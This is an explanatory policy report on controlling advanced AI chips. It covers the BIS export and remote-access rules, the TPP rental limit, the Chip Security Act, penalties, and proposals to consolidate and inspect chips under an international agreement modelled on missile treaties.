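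License requirements depend on a company's nationality as well as its location. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a license wherever it operates. The same applies to Macau and the other countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include Russia, Iran and North Korea.

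Some advanced chips can go to China legally. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening customers, and an independent laboratory in the US must test the product. An investigator who finds an H200 in Shanghai therefore has to check the license records and the delivery date before calling it smuggled. BIS applies a presumption of denial to more powerful chips, so it normally refuses those applications.

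### Why control weakens abroad

Before the first shipment, BIS only has to refuse permission, and a seller that ships anyway loses the sale if it is caught. Once the chips are abroad, BIS has to find out about any resale and rely on others to stop it. Its officers can't enter a Malaysian data center without permission, and the original seller has already been paid, so it no longer risks losing the sale.

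Refusing a new shipment is much easier than making someone in another country switch off a working data center. BIS ran into this problem when it published its guidance in May 2026, because some of the affected companies were already using the chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* reports that BIS let bona fide data center operators keep using, storing and servicing their installed chips until further notice.

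Unlike BIS, the host country can send inspectors into the building, demand the electricity bills and seize the servers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could then compare the two figures. A site that had imported 10,000 H100s should draw very roughly 14 MW when they are all running. If it drew only 3 MW, an inspector should ask where the rest of the chips were.

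However, BIS can pressure host countries. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. That could persuade a government to inspect a suspicious site, but such pressure takes longer than moving a cluster by truck.

### Licenses for five more countries

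On November 16, 2026, BIS released a 132-page rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors." It took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue it.

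The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. When it reviews an application, it looks at how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with US investigators. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive. The rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved parties.

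US companies and their subsidiaries can still receive chips in the five countries without a license, but the supplier must send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. A monitor could use these reports to start a chip registry. The reports show what arrived but not whether it is still there, which an inspector could later check by comparing them with what is in the data hall.

The licensing requirement should make the existing smuggling routes harder to use. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that smugglers would move to countries such as Bhutan or Nepal. BIS can add countries to the list, but it would first have to notice the new route. McGuire would prefer the US government to have at least some visibility into any purchase of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips, wherever the buyer is. The government would then not have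 to guess the next route, although smugglers could respond by placing smaller orders.

### The limit on rented computing power

The rule also restricts what data centers may do with chips they already have. A supplier needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The requirement applies everywhere outside the United States.

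TPP stands for total processing performance. To calculate it, BIS multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. McGuire's figure is about 800 H100s, or 200 of the most advanced Blackwell chips. The second number makes sense for the GB300, which performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of about 60,000. A data center could rent Chinese customers two full GB300 racks, with 144 chips, but not three.

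The formula counts a GB300 chip as nearly four H100s because of its speed with 4-bit numbers. With the 8-bit numbers that leading labs use for training, a GB300 is only a little more than twice as fast as an H100. A company that trains with 8-bit numbers therefore gets more computing power within the limit from 760 H100s than from 200 GB300s.

The limit is too low for competitive training at a single site. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about five and a half weeks and 10²⁵ in just over a year. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 50 years. WilmerHale points out that the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule replaces, would have let companies export more than twice this amount without a license.

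BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so a company can't get around the limit by splitting its servers between two buildings that share the work. But a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated operators, 14,000 in all, and connect them itself using newer training methods that need little bandwidth. This would probably break the rule, but no single operator would see the whole arrangement.

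BIS tries to deal with hidden arrangements by requiring suppliers to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. The rule also covers a customer outside China that trains or provides AI models for a Chinese company. Law firms differ on what happens if the data center won't answer, though a careful supplier would refuse to ship in either case. WilmerHale writes that BIS will presume the supplier knew of a violation, whereas A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls the refusal a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead.

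The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems," such as the software that chooses products for online shoppers. The data center may provide the computing power only for this purpose, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. This will be hard to check from outside, because the same chips can also train a chatbot without being moved. An inspector would need to see what software the chips were running.

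The table shows how US law treats some movements of Blackwell servers, assuming nobody qualifies for a special exception.

| What happens | Term in US law | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships servers from the US to a Malaysian company | export | yes |
| A supplier ships servers from the US to an American company's site in Malaysia | export | no, but monthly reports |
| The Malaysian company sells them to a firm in Thailand | reexport | yes |
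| It sells them to another Malaysian company | transfer within a country | yes |
| It moves them between its own halls in Malaysia for the same use | none | usually not |
| It starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese firms | transfer within a country | yes |
| A reseller sends them to Shanghai | reexport | yes, and BIS would normally refuse |
| A Chinese firm rents servers in Virginia | none | not under this rule |

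### Existing contracts and legal doubts

A data center that already rents a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies has until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to obtain a license, or it may lose access to future exports. BIS hasn't defined "significant," though A&O Shearman thinks it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. The rule also doesn't specify which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

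Some operators may already have violated export controls. BIS now maintains that its 2023 controls always covered chips exported to a data center where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. This surprised lawyers, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) suggests that BIS is presenting a new rule as an old one. If BIS's reading holds up, investigators might be able to act against a company such as Megaspeed for renting out its chips, without having to prove that any of them reached China. They could look for rental contracts and payment records, which could be easier to find than a smuggled server.

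It is unclear whether BIS has the authority to do all of this. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise cloud companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS now treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer of the chips. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, as Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. An operator that challenged the rule in court could argue that BIS wouldn't have needed the bill if it already had the power.

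### Renting chips instead of moving them

Renting lets a company use a distant cluster without moving any hardware. A developer in Beijing can log in to servers in Johor, upload its training data and download the finished model. The servers stay at their declared site, so they would pass an inventory check or a location ping.

Renting chips abroad grew out of the export controls. National Law Review reports that China's legal demand for advanced chips fell while its neighbors became some of the world's top importers, largely to supply Chinese customers remotely. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad provide two-fifths of China's AI computing power. As rumors of the new rule spread, Chinese AI companies tried to secure more capacity at overseas data centers before it arrived, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

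A company can carry its data abroad instead of sending it over the internet. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with 15 hard drives each in their luggage. The drives held at least 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and the engineers used them to train a model they could take home.

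Eighty terabytes would take about 18 hours to send over a dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but far longer over an ordinary international link shared with other users. Flying the data also avoids a large, unusual transfer that someone might notice. The finished model is even easier to carry because it would fit on a single drive.

Customs officers looking for AI chips would have had no reason to stop the engineers, and US chip export rules don't generally cover a Chinese company's own data. The servers are easier to regulate. If the 300 servers had eight H100s each, they would supply about 38 million TPP, three times the new limit, and renting them to a Chinese company would now require a license regardless of how the data got there.

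### Whether demand will move to the United States

McGuire's main criticism is that the rule doesn't apply inside the United States. He expects Chinese companies to stop renting in Johor and start renting in Northern Virginia, which has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in the world. He calls this a "huge loophole" and says the Commerce Department could close it right away.

The move would probably be slower than he suggests. New grid connections in parts of the US can take years, so Chinese customers would mostly have to outbid American ones for existing chips. The move would help a monitor, because American investigators can subpoena a cloud company in Virginia and search its building with a warrant, and anyone sending the servers to China would first have to get them out of the US. But if the aim is to limit China's computing power, it makes no difference whether the chips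 are in Virginia or Malaysia.

WilmerHale notes that the limit on rented computing power has no exception for data centers that US companies operate overseas. An American cloud company can bring servers into Malaysia without a license, but it still needs one to rent large numbers of them to a Chinese developer.

China may also restrict these arrangements. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not offering them to foreigners through a website or app. Under these rules, a Chinese developer that wanted to run a restricted model on rented servers in Malaysia might need permission from both governments. The controls are still a draft, so it is too early to say how often that would happen.

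### The Chip Security Act

The November rule relies largely on what suppliers know about their customers. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported chips are. Bloomberg reporter Eastland describes the permitted mechanisms as location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. An exporter might use timed pings or an inventory system backed by periodic on-site audits.

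As introduced in May 2025, the bill would have given the department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, and a year to study stronger mechanisms that it could require later. If the president signed a law with the same deadline at the end of December 2026, the first requirement would take effect around the end of June 2027. It would cover new exports, so it would do little about the millions of chips already abroad.

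The bill would also require an exporter to tell BIS promptly if it received credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its authorized location, or that someone had tampered with the security mechanism. At present, a company that learns of a suspicious resale may prefer to stay quiet to avoid embarrassment. How much this requirement would help depends on what counts as credible. If a whole hall of chips stopped answering pings, BIS would want to know within a day, but an exporter might reasonably wait to hear whether there had been a power cut.

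The bill bars the department from requiring a kill switch, a mechanism for disabling chips remotely. This addresses the objection that hackers or the US government could shut down a customer's data center, but it also means a diverted chip can keep running after BIS locates it.

On December 4, 2026, Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defense act, after the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed. Congress had not yet voted to pass it. Congress has passed a defense act every year for more than half a century, so the bill has a good chance, but in 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort to strip another chip bill from the same legislation. People familiar with the matter said negotiators had made only minimal changes, but the final text was not yet public, so the deadlines could still change.

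The same package is due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against Chinese companies remotely using chips in overseas data centers. As Eastland describes them, these provisions would not solve the Northern Virginia problem.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that the government can't enforce a restriction on where chips go if it doesn't know where they are. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the country tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to." Pings are well suited to this modest goal.

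The industry also objects that the bill could reduce trust in American chips and raise costs. In its statement against the bill, SIA (2026), the chipmakers' trade association, says its members oppose diversion but warns that rushing complex and costly security features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that the bill could create new compliance costs for Nvidia. Trust is the more serious concern, because foreign buyers could switch to another supplier if they thought Washington was watching them. However, Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use its own tracking software, so it evidently thinks they will tolerate some monitoring.

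A smuggler can also buy chips inside the United States and ship them out under a false description, as prosecutors say a front company in Florida did. If chipmakers fitted the mechanism only to declared exports, those chips wouldn't have it. Fitting it to every chip would solve this and would probably be simpler than making two versions.

### Blacklisting and stopping shipments

BIS's quickest response to suspected diversion is to stop further deliveries. It can write to a supplier and require a license for particular goods or customers. The November rule allows such letters for data centers that might rent too much to Chinese firms. BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. Anyone sending US-controlled goods to a listed company needs a license, which BIS will usually refuse.

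Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years by the time the government blacklisted it in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal. Blacklisting makes it harder for Megaspeed to buy more chips or replace broken ones, but it doesn't remove the ones already installed. If 9% of a cluster's chips failed each year and the owner couldn't get spares, 83% would still be working after two years.

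A blacklisted owner can also start a new company. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to any business at least half owned by listed companies, but in November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Even in force, the rule would not apply to a new company that the owner put in a friend's name.

### Fines and prosecution

Penalties can be large, but they tend to come late. In February 2026, Applied Materials, a US maker of chip factory equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending $126 million of equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea. BIS says this was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. The shipments took place in 2021 and 2022. An AI chip stays useful for about four years, so a similar delay in a smuggling case would let the buyer use the chips for most of their working lives.

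Companies that report their own violations usually receive lighter penalties. The German firm Bosch disclosed unlicensed shipments worth $72 million to Huawei and agreed in June 2026 to a BIS penalty of half that amount. BIS is now inviting operators that violated the 2023 controls, as it interprets them, to come forward too. Self-disclosure may let monitors learn where chips went without having to investigate.

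The maximum fine of twice the goods' value may not deter smugglers. Servers on China's black market have sold for about 50% more than in the US. If smugglers had no other costs, a 25% chance of paying the maximum fine would, on average, just cancel that profit. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators detect 25% of smuggling, but detection doesn't always lead to a fine, and a front company may have no money to pay one.

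Individuals also risk up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations, which is probably a stronger deterrent for people US authorities can arrest. A trial in the Super Micro case may reveal more about how the alleged scheme worked, which could help investigators recognize similar ones.

None of these measures recovers the chips. US officers can't seize servers once they are in China, and Chinese law doesn't require the Chinese authorities to seize them. Seizure also wouldn't undo the work the chips had already done. If a company had trained a model on a diverted cluster, it could still run copies of that model on other computers.

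### Chips that need a license to operate

Representative Bill Foster plans to propose operating licenses that would control whether a chip can run. The details aren't public, but one possible design is a signed digital permit, stored on the chip, that expires after a set time. BIS or the manufacturer would renew the permit for chips that passed their location checks. A chip smuggled to Shanghai would not get a renewal and would stop working when its permit expired.

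Shorter permits would limit how much computing a cluster could do before its permit expired. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, enough to train a substantial model, but only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ in seven days. With weekly renewals, however, an outage at the licensing service could shut down honest customers' data centers within days, whereas a 90-day permit would leave plenty of time to fix the problem.

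Operating licenses would not bring back a diverted chip, but they would make it much less valuable to steal. They would work only on chips designed or updated to require them, and a government with enough time might find a way around the check. The proposal also goes against the spirit of the Chip Security Act's ban on mandatory kill switches, because a customer who failed to get a license renewed would have a server that no longer worked, even without a shutdown command.

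## Moving chips into monitored sites under an international agreement

An international agreement could require owners to move their chips into a few large sites, which inspectors can watch more easily than thousands of small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten found this requirement, called consolidation, in only one of the eight proposals they compared. That proposal also has the strictest limit on training runs.

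### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the proposal as a full treaty text with commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet want such an agreement and that many of its numbers are guesses.

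The draft would require any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Two eight-chip H100 servers exactly reach the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. A single B200 server would exceed the limit because it counts as about 18 H100s. There is also a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which two H200 servers would exceed even though H200s calculate no faster than H100s. Chips in different buildings count together if they work on the same job or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second.

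Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because 16 H100s, training with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a training run. Few individuals own that many, since 16 cost around $500,000 in 2025. A cheater could still spread 800 H100s over 50 sites of 16. If the sites could train together with no loss of speed, they would reach the limit in about 15 days. The draft forbids splitting clusters or rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring, but inspectors would not routinely visit sites this small.

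The main text gives countries 120 days to find, register and consolidate every cluster above the limit. An appendix sets a slower schedule for the smallest clusters:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Registered by | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| over 10,000 | day 1 | usually stay, with added monitoring |
| 1,000–10,000 | day 10 | monitored; the draft does not specify whether they move |
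| 100–1,000 | day 100 | move to a monitored site |
| 16–100 | year 2 | move to a monitored site |

The appendix is more realistic, because small clusters are the hardest to find. The biggest clusters come first because they are easy to find and could exceed the training limit within days.

After registration, each country would update its list at least every 90 days. To move chips, an owner would need approval and would have to give 14 days' notice, except in an emergency. A hurried move of 10,000 chips takes one to two weeks, so an owner who ignored the rule could have the cluster running elsewhere within 14 days.

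Consolidation would not change who owns the chips. A company whose servers moved could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

If inspectors could not determine what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls this a last resort because it gives up the economic value of running existing AI models.

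### From declaration to reconciliation

Consolidation starts when owners declare their chips, listing type, location, connections and any serial numbers. A dishonest owner can leave some out. Officials could catch this by comparing the list with sales records, which might show that a university that declared 30 servers had bought 40. The comparison may fail for smuggled chips because, as Barnett notes, they can lack formal records. Governments could also buy chips from their owners, but few smugglers would accept less than the black-market price.

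Inspectors should count the chips while the servers are still running, because they can verify a chip's identity cryptographically only while it is running. Counting servers is not enough, because an owner could remove the 24 kg board that holds all eight chips and ship the rest. An H100 server weighs 130 kg with its board and about 106 kg without it, so weighing the server would reveal a missing board unless the owner had added ballast.

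A crew then boxes each server, and an inspector puts a numbered seal on the box. Someone could swap the server for a replica between the count and the sealing, so an inspector has to keep the server in sight during that time. Once the box is sealed, a thief would have to break or copy the seal, and the next inspector can look for signs of either.

A driver could make a detour and unload some boxes. A trailer with boxes stacked two high carries 88 servers, which contain 704 chips. The chips cost about $24 million in total at their release price, and together they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 days. A tracker on the trailer would reveal the detour, and broken seals would show which boxes someone had opened. Scher and colleagues want international inspectors to accompany all major transfers.

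At the destination, a different team should compare seal numbers and weights with the departure list. A corrupt clerk could sign for boxes that never arrived. The shortfall would show up when the site switched on its servers and some did not respond, but a site short of power might not switch them on for months. Until then, inspectors could test a random sample on a bench.

Some servers will arrive broken, so a thief could explain missing chips as breakage. The draft therefore counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed.

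The last step is to reconcile the records:

missing chips = declared − received − in transit − certified destroyed

If owners declared 1,000,000 chips for transfer, and inspectors could account for 990,000 received, 8,000 in transit and 1,800 destroyed, 200 would be missing, enough to fill 25 servers. Nuclear inspectors have a harder problem because they often measure bulk material and have to allow for measurement error. Chips have serial numbers, so inspectors could identify each missing chip and find out where it was last seen.

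The records would have to be very accurate. Losing 0.1% of a million chips would mean losing 1,000, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Even perfect records would leave out undeclared chips.

### Moving a million chips

Nobody has published a count of the chips in clusters small enough to move. One million, about 5% of the world's AI chips, is a useful illustrative figure.

| One million H100s in eight-chip servers | Amount |
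|---|---|
| Servers | 125,000 |
| Weight without packaging | about 16,000 tonnes |
| Truckloads by that weight | about 800 |
| Weight in boxes | about 24,000 tonnes |
| Truckloads with boxes stacked two high | about 1,400 |
| Floor area for the boxes in one layer | about 105,000 square meters |
| Power to run them, including cooling | about 1.4 gigawatts |
| Price at release | $34 billion |

The pace would depend more on the number of sites to visit than on trucks, since 1,400 truckloads over 120 days is only about 12 a day. If the average cluster had 200 chips, the million chips would be spread over 5,000 sites, and crews would have to empty about 42 sites a day. At three days per site, including travel, this would take 125 teams working without a break. If the average cluster had only 50 chips, it would take 500 teams.

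For comparison, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use but labor-intensive and hard to scale.

Power at the receiving sites is a bigger constraint. The million chips would need more power than OpenAI's Abilene campus, which requires about a gigawatt. Some could go into existing data centers with spare room, but a large new site usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. xAI built out its first 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days, which is almost exactly the draft's deadline. To match that deadline, the coalition would need ten projects of that size and speed at once. If every site were new, the land, buildings and fixed equipment would cost about $15 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

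The coalition could avoid the power shortage at first by storing the servers in warehouses, which need hardly any power. The boxed servers would cover about 15 soccer fields in one layer, or half that if stacked. Chips in sealed boxes can't train anything, so storage would achieve the agreement's main aim immediately. But if H100s stay useful for about four years, leaving a million idle would waste roughly $160 million a week. Universities and small companies would also lose their computing while the chips were stored, unless governments rented capacity for them elsewhere. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare receiving sites before the agreement takes effect, which would shorten the time in storage.

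### Monitoring chips where they stand

The alternative is to leave the chips in place and monitor them there, as the draft does for most large data centers. Baker and colleagues propose three technical layers of monitoring for operations that use thousands of chips for months. Security features inside the chips could log the chips' activity, network taps could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing. Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed, but much of the technology does not exist yet.

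Harack and colleagues would have inspectors check all the equipment in a data center and then watch its exits and staff, with sensors to detect tampering. They estimate that monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, while new features inside chips would take years. They expect that countries could verify rules on data center computing within a few years with a serious effort.

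A simpler version is possible now. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow external one, which would be fast enough to answer users' text requests but too slow to train a model efficiently with other groups.

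Whether moving chips is cheaper depends on how many people each site needs. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so 5,000 small sites holding a million chips would need 25,000. If the same chips were in 20 sites with 50 inspectors each, 1,000 people would be enough. At $100,000 per person, consolidation would save $2.4 billion a year. The savings would take more than six years to pay for $15 billion of new buildings, which is longer than the chips stay useful. On cost alone, it makes sense to move small clusters into existing halls but not to build new campuses for them.

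Consolidation might also be temporary. Scher and colleagues think two to five years of research could produce chips secure enough to monitor remotely, although replacing or retrofitting existing chips would take longer. If that worked, owners could eventually move their hardware back to their own facilities.

### Secrecy, sovereignty and vulnerable sites

Companies and governments may not want their hardware in a building that foreign inspectors can enter. Avellar rates on-site inspections as invasive and location pings as not invasive, but a ping can't show what a chip is computing. Military sites are the hardest case. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to include them, and that even an honest government would struggle to prove it had no hidden chips there.

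Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in shipping containers. Inspectors from both sides would check a container before its owner took it to a secret location, and monitoring equipment inside would keep reporting over a network. If contact stopped for too long, the owner would have to bring the container back. They call the idea highly speculative. The sensors might reveal the location, for example by recording when the tremor from a distant explosion arrived, and many repairs would require taking the container back to the inspectors.

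Sovereignty also limits what consolidation can achieve. The draft lets each country gather its chips on its own territory, so a government that withdrew would keep them all, already installed in data centers with plenty of electricity. Harack and colleagues consider placing some chips in a neutral country, which would give a government more to lose by withdrawing. But the neutral country could seize those chips, so a government would have to trust it.

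Inspectors would also need permission to search a suspected site for undeclared chips. This visit, called a challenge inspection, would require consensus in an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China. Either country could block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious weakness in an agreement between rivals. If the council approved the visit, the host would have 24 hours to grant access, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site during that time. The agreement would allow at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year.

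Large, well-known sites are also easy to attack, as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers showed. Scher and colleagues see this vulnerability as partly useful, because a government would hesitate to start a forbidden training run in a building that its rivals could disable. But the same attack would cut off everyone who used those chips legally. If the million chips were in five sites, losing one would remove 20% of the computing power, compared with 5% if there were 20 sites. At 50 inspectors per site, the 15 extra sites would need 750 more people, which seems justified by the added resilience.

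### What the missile treaties offer

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with mobile missiles, which either side could move by truck and hide. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the START I treaty of 1991 limited longer-range ones.

START I required a unique identifier on each mobile long-range missile, so an inspector could tell a declared missile from an extra one. This approach carries over well to chips, which already have serial numbers. Many also have a secret key that can be used to verify their identity.

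The treaties also required notice of movements. The INF Treaty let a country report a missile's journey up to 48 hours after it ended, while the draft AI agreement requires notice 14 days before a chip leaves. This stricter rule is workable because data centers rarely need to move at short notice. START I also confined road-mobile launchers to small declared areas except during exercises and other permitted movements, much as the draft would confine chips to declared sites.

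The INF Treaty's permanent monitoring at factory gates is harder to copy at a data center. For up to 13 years, the treaty let inspectors watch the exits of a former missile plant in each country. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. A board with eight AI chips fits in a suitcase, so guards at a data center would have to search cars and bags as well as trucks. They would also have to handle a steady flow of legitimate shipments, because chips at a large site break every day.

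*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors could also tell some missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and argues that no comparable test can detect whether an AI system will cause harm. Chips pose the same problem because an H100 in a declared hall could be running a legal chatbot or a forbidden training run, whereas a banned missile was a violation wherever an inspector found it.

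The two countries destroyed about 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty, and there are now roughly 7,500 times as many AI chips. The missiles belonged to two governments, while companies and universities in many countries own the chips. If the US government took chips, it would have to compensate their owners. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation, so reaching an agreement on chips could take far longer than the 120 days allowed for carrying it out.

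Gate monitoring would work better at the plants that package AI chips and build them into servers than at data centers. There are far fewer of these plants, and inspectors could record each chip before its first owner received it. The missile treaties also placed permanent monitors at factories, while inspectors visited missile bases only occasionally.
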